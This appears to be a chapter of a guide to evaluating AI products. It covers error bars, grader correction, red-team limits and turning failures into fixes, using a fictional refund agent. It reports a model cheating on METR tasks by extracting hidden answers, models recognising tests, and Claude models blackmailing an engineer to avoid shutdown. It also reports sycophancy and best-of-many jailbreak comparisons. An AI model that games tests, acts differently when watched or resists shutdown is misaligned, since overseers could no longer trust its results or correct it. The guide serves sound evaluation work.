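Later in 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as well. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 problems as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged problem, forming their own opinions before seeing the automatic analysis, and judged 249 to be broken.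 OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, though the closer reviews covered only flagged problems and so could not find defects the filter had missed.

The engineers and the agents differed most over tests that were too lenient. The engineers named this as the main defect in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. A lenient test passes a fix that does only part of the job, so studying failures doesn't reveal it. Many passes must have been undeserved or lucky. If 30% of the problems were broken and no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 70%, but models had reached 80.3%.

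These benchmarks measure programming ability, but OpenAI also uses results like these in safety decisions under its Preparedness Framework. A test that rejects correct answers could make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is. An evaluator can look for both kinds of defect by solving a few cases by hand before the first run, then reading the failures and some of the passing answers after each run.

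## What a result supports and what it does not

In its final test, the refund agent received 400 unauthorised requests and paid none of them. Customers and fraudsters will soon send it far more than 400, and the evaluator has to tell the shop what to expect. That takes some arithmetic and a judgement about how closely the test resembles real use.

Suppose an earlier version of the agent, tested four weeks before launch, paid 12 of 400 unauthorised requests. A week later, the version planned for launch paid four of 400 new requests written to the same plan. After the engineers changed the payment system, the agent paid none.

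| Test | Wrong payments | Observed rate | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks before launch | 12 of 400 | 3.0% | 1.7% to 5.2% |
| Three weeks before launch | 4 of 400 | 1.0% | 0.4% to 2.5% |
| One week before launch | 0 of 400 | 0% | Up to about 0.75% |

### From a count to a range

The ranges for the first two tests are 95% confidence intervals. If the evaluator repeated the test many times with new requests and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For low rates like these, the Wilson formula works well:

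(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.03 and n = 400, the interval is 1.7% to 5.2%.

A simpler method takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this method for large tests. It gives 1.3% to 4.7% for the first test, which is close enough. But for the last test it gives 0% to 0%, as if 400 clean cases proved that a failure was impossible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the simple method for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, on which the method relies.)

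The agent's false refusals also need an interval. In the final test, the agent failed to pay 11 of 400 customers who were owed a refund, which met the agreed limit of 12. But the interval for its false refusal rate runs from 1.5% to 4.9%, and the shop's human staff wrongly turn away about 3%, so the shop can't claim that the agent treats honest customers at least as well as the staff do.

These intervals account only for chance in which cases ended up in the test, and they assume that the 400 requests are like a random sample from a larger group. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes how well a system does on a fixed set of questions from how well it would do on all similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly on the larger group.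 The shop cares about the larger group, because the requests the agent receives in future won't be exactly those 400.

### What zero failures can show

If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when r is roughly 3/n, an approximation called the "rule of three". For 400 cases with no failures, this rate is 0.75%. At that rate, a thousand attempted frauds would lead to seven or eight wrong payments and cost up to about $1,500.

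Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean cases. An agent that paid one unauthorised request in a thousand would pass the shop's test of 400 about two times in three. The "none in 400" criterion is good at catching a missing check on a common path, but it would usually miss a rare fault.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Her example is AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, passing all 520 requests lowers the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result lowers those odds by less than a quarter. She concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for common failures but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Kaur works for a security company's research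 lab, which may have an interest in selling other kinds of testing, but her arithmetic is simple to check.

For rare failures, other evidence is often easier to get than more test cases. The refund agent's ownership check is ordinary software, so an engineer can read the code, confirm that every kind of refund goes through it, and write a test for each path. Together with the 400 clean cases, that gives the shop much better grounds for confidence than another 2,600 chats would.

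A skilled red team can also provide strong evidence even when it finds nothing. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a team breaks into 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If that team fails to break into a system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall ninefold. A team that breaks into 90% of both kinds provides no evidence either way. But few companies know these rates for their own red teams.

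A published result of "0%" may not mean that there were no failures. One failure in 400 is 0.25%, which rounds to 0%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared the counts published by several developers and found that the developers had counted different things. One result came from repeated runs of a single task, while others counted a task once after as many as 30 attempts. Anyone reporting a zero should therefore give the number of cases, the number of attempts at each, and the rounding.

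### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The payment ledger shows whether money moved, so the wrong-payment counts need no correction. A team without a test shop might instead have a model grader read the chats. Suppose validation against human labels shows that the grader catches 90% of wrong payments (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 98% of the other chats (its specificity).

If the agent really made 12 wrong payments in 400 chats, the grader would flag about 11 of those. It would also wrongly flag 2% of the other 388 chats, or about eight. The total is 19, or 4.75%, more than half as high again as the true rate. This formula corrects for both kinds of mistake:

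true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With these numbers it is (0.0475 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or about 3.1%. The difference from 3.0% comes from rounding the number of flags to 19.

The corrected rate is less certain than it looks because the grader's error rates are also estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. Suppose people labelled 300 chats to check the grader, which caught 45 of 50 wrong payments and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 250 chats. The interval for the agent's true rate then runs from 0% to about 6.5%. It includes zero because five false alarms are compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 4.6%, which would explain nearly all of the 19 flags.

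With only 19 flags, the evaluator should just read the flagged chats. About eight would turn out to be false alarms, and the only errors left would be the one or so wrong payments that the grader missed. The formula is more useful when there is too much to read. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs to correct a grader's judgements on 65,704.

No formula can correct the results of a grader that flags nothing. If the shop's grader flagged none of the 400 chats, the corrected rate would be −2.3%, which is impossible. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe a real case at their own company, which runs a food-ordering agent for a coffee brand in Singapore. The automatic check flagged none of 100 simulated conversations, but human review of the same conversations confirmed 23 defects.

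The model grader had noted suspected bugs of this kind in 125 of 220 conversations. But the check that could fail a conversation covered only technical breakdowns and a few fixed rules, and nobody had connected it to the grader's scores. A team can avoid the same mistake by running a few known failures through the whole pipeline to confirm that they are marked as failures. Zhang and colleagues chose many difficult conversations, so their agent probably had fewer defects in ordinary use.

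A grader's errors can also distort a comparison between two systems. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which half of all attacks succeed against each system and the grader is 80% accurate on both. Because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on each, it reports success rates of 46% and 60%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes real data in which graders were much better at judging one model's answers to biology questions than another's. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on only one of them could produce a confident result in favour of the worse model. If a new version of the refund agent writes longer apologies, the grader's error rates may change, so the evaluator should label some chats from both versions.

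### Comparing two versions

The agent made 12 wrong payments in the first test and four in the second. Fisher's exact test is a common way to check whether such a difference could be luck. It calculates how often the 16 wrong payments would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 4 if both versions were equally likely to make them. This would happen about 7% of the time (p ≈ 0.07).

By convention, many researchers call a difference statistically significant only if p is below 0.05. Here is what the evaluator could honestly tell the product manager:

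> The new version paid fewer strangers in our tests, 4 in 400 compared with 12 in 400. That is encouraging, but we would see a difference at least this large about 7% of the time even if nothing had improved.

The evaluator should not say that the new version reduces wrong payments by two-thirds or that the versions are equally risky, because the test was too small to show either. The data are also compatible with a much smaller improvement or none.

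Whether a result passes the 0.05 threshold can also depend on the test used. A chi-squared test, another standard method, gives about 0.04 for the same numbers. An evaluator who tried both could pick whichever result the launch team preferred, so the team should choose the method and the criterion before the run. Miller also recommends calculating in advance how many cases a comparison needs. To have a good chance of detecting a drop from 3% to 1%, the shop would need roughly 800 requests for each version.

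The shop can get stronger evidence from fewer requests by running both versions on the same ones. Suppose the new version's four wrong payments were all on requests that the old version had also wrongly paid. Then eight requests would have gone from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, which would happen by luck less than 1% of the time. The shop used new requests because the engineers had seen the old ones and might have fixed only those. It could get both advantages by running each version on a set of requests that the engineers never see.

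A conclusion can be sound despite weak statistics if the evaluator knows why the result changed. Wrong payments fell from four to zero after the engineers' fix, which gives a p-value of about 0.12, so the drop alone could easily be luck. But the evaluator can look up the four requests that had led to wrong payments and see that the payment system now rejects each one because the customer doesn't own the order.

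A comparison also requires the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published claim that one method of getting past a model's safeguards succeeded 89% of the time and another only 31%. The first figure was based on the best of 392 responses to each request, and the second on a single response. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. When the researchers sent an older model harmful requests 50 times each, without using any method to get past its safeguards, at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. For the same reason, if the refund agent fails 3% of the time, a fraudster who tries ten times has about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent.

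### Repeated and related cases

All these calculations assume that each case is separate evidence. The shop's cases are not entirely separate, because a fraud investigator wrote the scenarios and a model produced variations on them. Suppose there are 40 scenarios with ten variations each. If the agent always treats all ten variations the same way, the 400 cases provide only as much evidence as 40, and zero failures would only show that the failure rate is below about 7%.

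If 400 cases consist of 40 groups of ten variations, they are usually worth somewhere between 40 and 400 independent cases. Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten variations and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the 400 cases are worth about 108 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate after zero failures then rises from 0.75% to about 2.8%.

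This happens in well-known benchmarks too. When Miller allowed for the shared passages in DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error for Anthropic models was about three times as large. Similarly, running each of the 40 scenarios a hundred times would show how consistently the agent handles them, but not how it would handle a scenario the investigator didn't think of.

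An evaluator can deal with much of this by reporting the number of scenarios next to the number of cases and calculating the interval from the scenario results. When there are few scenarios, even the formulas adjusted for grouping can give unreliable intervals. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* compared several methods on simulated grouped data, and only a Bayesian model that represented the groups explicitly gave reliable intervals at every sample size.

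### Discovery and prevalence

The 3% failure rate from the first test covers only unauthorised requests that the shop's own team wrote. A manager could easily misread it as "3% of refunds go to the wrong person". To estimate that figure, the shop would need to know how many real requests are unauthorised. Suppose it handles 100,000 refund chats a month, and one in 200 comes from someone with no right to the money. At a 3% failure rate, those 500 attempts would lead to 15 wrong payments, or 0.015% of all chats.

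Even that estimate depends on how the test requests were chosen. Suppose all 12 wrong payments were in store credit, which made up half the requests. The agent then paid 6% of unauthorised requests for store credit and none for card refunds. If 90% of unauthorised requests in real use were for store credit, the overall rate would be 5.4%. Once fraudsters found wording that worked, they would keep using it, so the rate could rise much further without any change to the agent.

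Palia and colleagues describe this as the difference between discovery (finding out that a failure can happen) and prevalence. Measuring prevalence requires a defined population of users, a fair way of sampling from it, and an estimate of how often people encounter the situation. Red teaming rarely provides these, and Chouldechova and colleagues think much of it is best seen as an "existence proof", which doesn't require a rate.

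One verified failure can be enough to act on. If the refund agent reads out a customer's delivery address to their violent former partner in a single test, the shop should fix the problem before launch. The harm is severe and the fix is easy, so the shop doesn't need to run thousands more cases to get a reliable failure rate first.

The evaluator should confirm that the failure is real by reproducing it, checking the ledger or the tool's records, and ruling out faults in the test shop, which caused 14 apparent false refusals in the full run. It also matters how realistic the conditions were. A failure that requires an attacker to have staff access to the payment system is a different finding from one that requires only an order number.

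The argument for acting without a rate is weaker when the harm is small or the fix is expensive. Every customer-service product turns away some honest customers, so a shop that stopped a launch after one false refusal would never launch anything. The shop needs to know its product's rate of false refusals and compare it with the rate for human staff.

### When the scoring rule changes the answer

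A result can also depend on how the evaluator scores ambiguous behaviour. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models software tasks and records how long each takes a skilled person. A model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three scoring rules:

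| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

The lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from earlier in the year, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

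Counting cheating as failure is METR's standard method, and it makes sense if the question is whether the model can do the work as instructed. But it could understate the model's ability, since a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly. Counting cheating as success measures whether the model reaches its goal by any means, which might interest a security team, but finding a leaked answer is weak evidence of programming ability. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so it isn't a neutral choice.

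METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other models. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The refund agent's test has a smaller version of the same problem. Under the shop's rule, a legitimate request that the agent passes to staff counts as a false refusal. If seven of the 11 false refusals were passed to staff, who paid those customers within a day, there would be only four under a more lenient rule. The team has to keep the rule it agreed on before the run, but the evaluator can report the seven cases separately so readers who prefer the other rule can apply it.

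### When the model recognises the test

A test predicts how a model will behave in real use only if the model behaves similarly in both. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. METR observed that Sol showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Neither this observation nor OpenAI's finding about GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much recognising the test changed the results, and that uncertainty makes the results harder to rely on.

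More cases won't solve it. Kaur points out that if a model works out that it is in a test and follows a single policy throughout, evaluators mostly learn more about that policy from extra cases. The confidence interval would shrink around a rate that may not apply when customers use the model.

METR was partly reassured that Sol's cheating was so obvious, and that OpenAI had detected and shared other incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that without deep access to the developer's internal systems, a test before release can't show whether a model is behaving better or just hiding its misbehaviour better.

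If the refund agent suspects a test, the payment system's ownership check still works the same way. But the suspicion could affect false refusals, which depend on the model's decisions. The evaluator should therefore give the test customers believable names and orders, look for remarks about testing in the agent's reasoning, and compare the test results with a sample of live chats after launch.

### Tying one claim to one decision

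Palia and colleagues trace the path from a product risk to a decision and identify six places where it can break. The examples here are for the refund agent:

| Where it breaks | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Identifying the risk | The team tests for rude or harmful replies and never considers store credit |
| Choosing the measurement | The grader rewards every completed refund without checking who owns the order |
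| Interpreting the number | A manager reads 3% of attacks as 3% of customers |
| Verifying the outcome | The team counts the agent's messages instead of payments in the ledger |
| Transferring evidence | The shop relies on the model developer's fraud tests, which used different tools |
| Deciding what is enough | The shop uses a test of $200 refunds to justify a limit of $2,000 |

A mistake at any of these points can make a precise number irrelevant to the decision. The proposed remedy is a written record that ties one claim about one version of the product to one decision. It describes the test's cases, conditions, grading and uncertainty, and names the person who accepts the remaining risk. Someone independent or from another team then challenges the reasoning. Reviewers judge whether the evidence supports the claim fully, partly or not at all, contradicts it, or leaves it undecided. "Not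 assessed" and "insufficient evidence" are acceptable entries.

The record ends with a short summary in a fixed form, which the evaluator could later reuse in the decision memo. For the refund agent it might read:

> We tested the launch version of the refund agent, with its planned instructions, tools and safeguards, on a final run of 800 requests. If real requests resemble those in the test, the results partially support the claim that the agent pays only account holders and pays nearly all of those who are owed a refund. They do not show that the agent wrongly pays fewer than about 0.75% of unauthorised requests, or that it resists attacks outside the four groups tested. The decision to let the agent pay without staff approval relies on this claim and is affected by both uncertainties. We therefore recommend launching with the $200 limit, a one-day hold on new store credit and a daily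 check of the ledger, and repeating the test if the model, the payment tools or the refund rules change.

Although the agent met both criteria, the results partially support the claim that it pays "only" account holders, because no finite test can fully support that claim. The team could narrow the claim to "met both criteria on these 800 requests", which the evidence fully supports, but it would then have to explain why the narrower claim is enough to launch.

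*The Illusion of Evaluation* is a position paper with no new data. Its 12 product examples are meant to prompt thinking and are not observed incidents. Palia and colleagues warn that the record could become "compliance theater" if a company rewards people for filling it in, and want studies of whether it changes tests or decisions. The full template has 13 groups of fields, which is a lot of paperwork for a minor feature. They suggest matching the detail to the seriousness of the decision, so a small team might write only the summary and attach the supporting numbers.

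## Giving findings to engineers: from a failed test to a fix

An engineer who reads that the refund agent paid 12 of 400 strangers knows that something is wrong, but not whether to change the instructions, the model or the payment code. Product teams often have evaluation results but cannot tell what to change, a problem van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap.

### Why results often lead nowhere

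The researchers interviewed the 19 practitioners in that study between February and May 2025. The practitioners worked at organisations ranging from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies, on products such as clinical transcription, legal research and voice assistants for cars. The researchers sorted their work into ten practices. Four were ways of testing: informal "vibe checks" (12 of the 19), user feedback (17), expert review (15) and automated tests (13). Three concerned the design of tests: turning vague qualities into something testable (14), choosing metrics (14) and building reusable tools (11). The other three were organisational: agreeing on what to evaluate (13), writing down their evaluation methods (6) and persuading colleagues that evaluation deserved time and money (10).

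The practitioners also described five challenges. Ten had trouble agreeing on the purpose of an evaluation, 13 on what a good result would look like, and 13 on which method to use. Ten lacked the equipment, stable software or people to run the tests. The most common challenge was the results-actionability gap, which 17 of the 19 described.

One cause of the gap is vague results. A team showed its chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The team accepted her criticism but couldn't tell from it whether to change the tone, the persona, the length of the answers or the order of the conversation. Numbers can be just as unhelpful. Another practitioner pointed out that a score of 4.6 out of ten is very hard to improve if nobody knows what caused it.

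The other cause is that these products have many interacting parts. A chatbot that answers questions from a company's documents may use one program to find passages, another to rank them, and a model with its own instructions and settings to write the answer. A bad answer can come from any of these or from a combination. One practitioner had to build a separate set of tests just to locate the source of a problem.

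A practitioner at a company that makes case-management software described a team that had agreed on what to measure and how, but not on what score the product needed or what to do if it fell short. The team had chosen to measure groundedness, meaning whether the customer's documents support the chatbot's answers, after a meeting in which designers, product managers and engineers discovered that they had been talking about different things. Groundedness was the option they objected to least. When the practitioner asked what the team would do about a groundedness score of 0.5, the best answer was "we'll monitor for trends", and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product.

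van der Maden and colleagues suggest three remedies:

- **Plan the evaluation from the start.** For each component, the team writes down its most likely failure, how to detect it and what to adjust. One participant used STPA, the hazard analysis described earlier, to link each test to a requirement, so a failed test identified the requirement that the product had not met.
- **Keep running notes.** The team records observations as it works, meets briefly each week to update its criteria, and asks experts to explain why an answer failed as well as marking it wrong. One team said that this saved weeks.
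- **Change one thing at a time.** The team changes only the instructions or only one setting, measures the effect, and records whether it kept the change. A team that couldn't isolate its problems often threw everything out and started over.

The researchers based these remedies on related work and on practices that participants described as successful, but did not test whether the remedies close the gap. Most participants built on other companies' models and could not retrain them. An evaluator at OpenAI or Anthropic can ask for changes to training, which gives them more ways to fix a problem but also more possible causes to investigate.

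### A finding that an engineer can use

"The refund agent failed 3% of the fraud test" is accurate, but an engineer can't do much with it. Here is a more useful version of the same finding:

| Part | The refund agent's finding |
|---|---|
| Exact version | The agent tested four weeks before launch, with saved copies of its model settings, instructions and tool code |
| Steps to reproduce | In the test shop, open a chat without logging in. Give the number of another person's order. When the agent refuses a card refund, ask for store credit. Check the ledger |
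| Result | 12 wrong payments in 400 unauthorised requests: 12 of 200 for store credit and none of 200 for card refunds. One of the 12 requests, repeated ten times, led to a payment seven times |
| Examples | The 12 chats with their tool calls and ledger entries, and 12 similar requests that the agent refused |
| Severity | Up to $200 per order. The shop can't recover credit once someone has spent it |
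| Suspected component | The refund tool, which checks names for card refunds but not for store credit |
| Owner | The payments team's engineering lead |
| Retest condition | No wrong payments in 400 unauthorised requests, and no more than 12 false refusals in 400 legitimate ones |

The request is repeated because an agent can behave differently each time. Eight of the 35 developers that Lee and colleagues interviewed were concerned about reproducing what their agents did. One had replaced a fixed keyword search with an agent that wrote its own queries, which made the product more adaptable "at a cost of repeatability". An engineer who tries the steps once, sees a refusal and closes the report may have got that refusal by chance. With the saved tool call, the engineer can also send the same instruction straight to the refund tool and see it pay the refund every time.

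The split between store credit and card refunds suggests a cause, so the evaluator should look for patterns like this before asking for a change. The engineer can also compare the 12 refused requests with the ones that led to payments. But the suspected component is still a guess, and the finding should keep it separate from what the evaluator observed. Otherwise the payments team might reject a correct observation because they disagree with the explanation.

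### Changing one thing at a time

To find out which change would stop the wrong payments, the engineers build three variants of the agent, each differing from the original in one way. The evaluator runs all four on the same 800 requests:

| Version | Wrong payments in 400 unauthorised requests | False refusals in 400 legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 8 |
| Rewritten instructions | 4 | 36 |
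| Newer model | 9 | 8 |
| Account check enforced in the refund tool's code | 0 | 10 |

The rewritten instructions tell the agent not to pay if it has any doubt about who is asking. Wrong payments drop to four, which is encouraging though not conclusive, but false refusals rise from eight to 36, three times the agreed limit. The agent has mostly become more reluctant to pay anyone. Since honest customers far outnumber fraudsters, the harm to the business would be greater than the table shows.

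The newer model makes three fewer wrong payments, which could easily be luck, so the shop has little reason to expect a model upgrade to solve the problem.

The account check in the refund tool is the only change that meets both criteria. Before issuing a card refund or store credit, the tool compares the account on the order with the logged-in account and rejects the request if they differ. In the logs, the agent still tried to give store credit to 11 strangers, and the tool rejected every attempt. The model's behaviour had barely changed, but the model could no longer cause a wrong payment by itself.

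Even apart from the numbers, the check is a stronger fix than the instructions. A model has to interpret its instructions again in every conversation, and a stranger can try to persuade it to ignore them. The check is code, so it applies the same rule whatever the stranger says, and it will keep doing so when the shop changes models.

The two additional false refusals occurred because each customer had merged two accounts, and their older orders still carried the old account number. The payments team can correct those records without weakening the check.

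The check can't stop a thief who has the customer's password. The agent might also still tell a stranger that the credit is on its way, so the engineers make the tool return a clear error, and the evaluator tests whether the agent reports it accurately.

The version in the table is a prototype that took a day to build in the test shop. The payments team needs about two more weeks to finish and review the real version. Meanwhile, the agent team adds a milder form of the new instructions to the version planned for launch, which still made four wrong payments in the full run.

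Testing changes one at a time can miss problems that appear only when the changes interact. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it too eager to please users. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback and memory, that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. A team should therefore test changes separately to find a cause, then test the combination it plans to release.

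Real faults can also overlap before anyone starts looking. In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that Claude Code, its coding agent, had become worse. It found three causes: a change to how much the model reasoned by default, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and a later instruction to write less. Each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. Splitting the complaints by model, date and settings could have separated the causes, which an average over all users would have mixed together.

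### Where to put the fix

An AI developer can fix a failure in the model, in the software around it, or in what users see. These are rough judgements of the options:

| Place | Speed | Cost | Likely side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Weeks, or the next model | High: new examples, training and a full retest | Changes in unrelated behaviour |
| Reward model, which scores answers during training | Weeks, or the next model | High, and the cause may be hard to find | The model learns to please the scorer in unexpected ways |
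| System instructions | Minutes to days | Low | False refusals and worse answers elsewhere; the model may ignore them |
| Classifier | Days to weeks | Moderate: labelled examples, and computing power for each request | False alarms, delays and missed attacks |
| Tool permissions | Days to weeks | Moderate: engineering work | The agent can do less |
| Interface | Days to weeks | Low to moderate | Extra steps for users, or warnings that they ignore |

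The system prompt is usually the quickest thing to change. OpenAI finished releasing a sycophantic model update on Friday 25 April 2025, and late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change was only a stopgap, because OpenAI thought the problem came from training. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believed that this reward and the other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

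An instruction that looks harmless can still have side effects. In Claude Code, Anthropic told the model to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and its final responses to 100. According to InfoQ (2026), weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of ablations, tests that remove one part at a time to see what it contributes. They found a 3% drop in quality for two models, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after adding it.

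xAI used the same method in July 2025, after its chatbot Grok had praised Hitler on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that an update had mistakenly brought back old instructions and was live for 16 hours. By testing parts of the instructions separately, xAI identified the lines responsible. In the statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, they include an instruction not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and another to match the tone of the post. Yet removing bad instructions doesn't mean that good ones can fix everything. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt without solving Grok's problems, Maginative reports. He blamed the underlying model.

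Agents can also break their instructions. The IBM developers in Lee and colleagues' study typically wrote an agent's rules into its prompt, including rules about permissions and information sharing. Eight developers worried the agent would break these rules, and one said such constraints were "not really constraints".

Fixing the training addresses the cause, but it can take months. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. The company first noticed the habit in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1, but found the first clue to its cause only with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of those mentioning goblins. Engineers then compared training answers with and without the creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward for sounding nerdy favoured answers that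 mentioned them. The habit had also spread to conversations without the Nerdy personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused some of the model's answers as training data.

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so the coding product needed a temporary instruction not to mention goblins. OpenAI had also withdrawn the Nerdy personality from the interface. This reduced mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4's reasoning version, but they increased again in GPT-5.5, which had never offered that personality. Removing the option could not undo what the models had already learned. The goblin mentions were mostly harmless, but an evaluator could trace a more serious behaviour in the same way, by finding where it is concentrated and then checking which rewards favour it.

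A classifier can catch a failure without retraining the main model, as Anthropic's spam detection does. For the refund agent, a classifier could flag chats that ask about several people's orders. It would sometimes flag a parent who shops for the whole family, so sending flagged chats to staff would be better than blocking them.

Tool permissions give firmer protection when a team can state the rule exactly, as with the account check. But Lee and colleagues found that developers lacked reliable ways to tell whether such controls worked. An evaluator can help by testing the old and new versions on harmful and legitimate requests.

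A change to the interface, such as Anthropic's voting banner, works well when the problem is what users know or expect. For the refund agent, a "log in to request a refund" button would save honest customers time, but the account check would still have to stop anyone who bypassed the button.

Teams often need both a quick fix and a lasting one. The evaluator should record them separately, because a quick fix, such as a temporary instruction to the model, can produce an acceptable test result without removing the cause of the failure. The finding should stay open until the lasting fix passes the retest.

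### Turning a failure into a regression test

After the fix, the evaluator turns the failure into a regression test, which checks that the problem hasn't come back. For the refund agent, this takes five steps:

1. Run the failed request on the old version and confirm that the test detects the wrong payment.
2. Run it on the fixed version and confirm that no payment goes out.
3. Add a matching legitimate request that the agent should pay.
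4. Add variations, such as a different order, another language or a longer conversation.
5. Run the set again whenever the model, instructions or tools change.

Running the test on the old version first is important because a faulty test might pass every version. The payments team can write a separate test that calls the refund tool directly. This test takes seconds, gives the same result every time, and can run after every change to the code. The full chats are slower, but they also show whether the agent explains the refusal properly and still pays honest customers.

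A single passing run is weak evidence that an occasional failure has been fixed. If a request used to cause a wrong payment one time in ten, the evaluator needs 29 clean runs in a row to bring the chance that an unfixed system would pass them all below 5%.

A known concern can go untested if it never becomes part of the release process. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related issues, but its pre-release tests didn't include one for sycophancy. It began adding one only after it withdrew the GPT-4o update.

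### The danger of training to the test

If engineers train a model on the failed cases, the model may learn to pass those cases without learning the general behaviour. The score then improves, and the test becomes worse at detecting the problem.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this danger at Anthropic. In fictional tests, older Claude models sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated thousands of similar situations and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant did not take the harmful option. The failure rate fell only from 22% to 15%, even though the training examples closely resembled the test.

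Improving the answers so that the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning reduced the failure rate to about 3%. Examples that looked much less like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, worked about as well as a set of test-like examples 28 times as large. The model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

A released model showed the same pattern. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate dropped almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differed in other ways, so this comparison alone can't show how much the training examples mattered. The experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence, though Anthropic designed both the training and the assessments.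 Kutasov and colleagues still think it makes sense to train directly on a narrow problem, such as one known way of getting past a model's safeguards.

The evaluator can give engineers enough examples to understand a failure and keep the rest of the test private. For the refund agent, engineers might receive 100 of the 400 unauthorised requests, while the evaluator saves the other 300 for the retest. If the agent improves only on the 100, it has probably learned those examples. Some of the private cases should come from new scenarios, because a model that has learned one story about a forged note may recognise the same story with different names. Each retest reveals a little about the private cases, so the evaluator has to replace them occasionally.

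### Automated researchers

AI agents can now do part of the work between a failed test and a fix. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an agent that trained models to reduce problems such as sycophancy and political bias. A larger Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of failure to fix, including deception, sycophancy, prompt injection and privacy violations.

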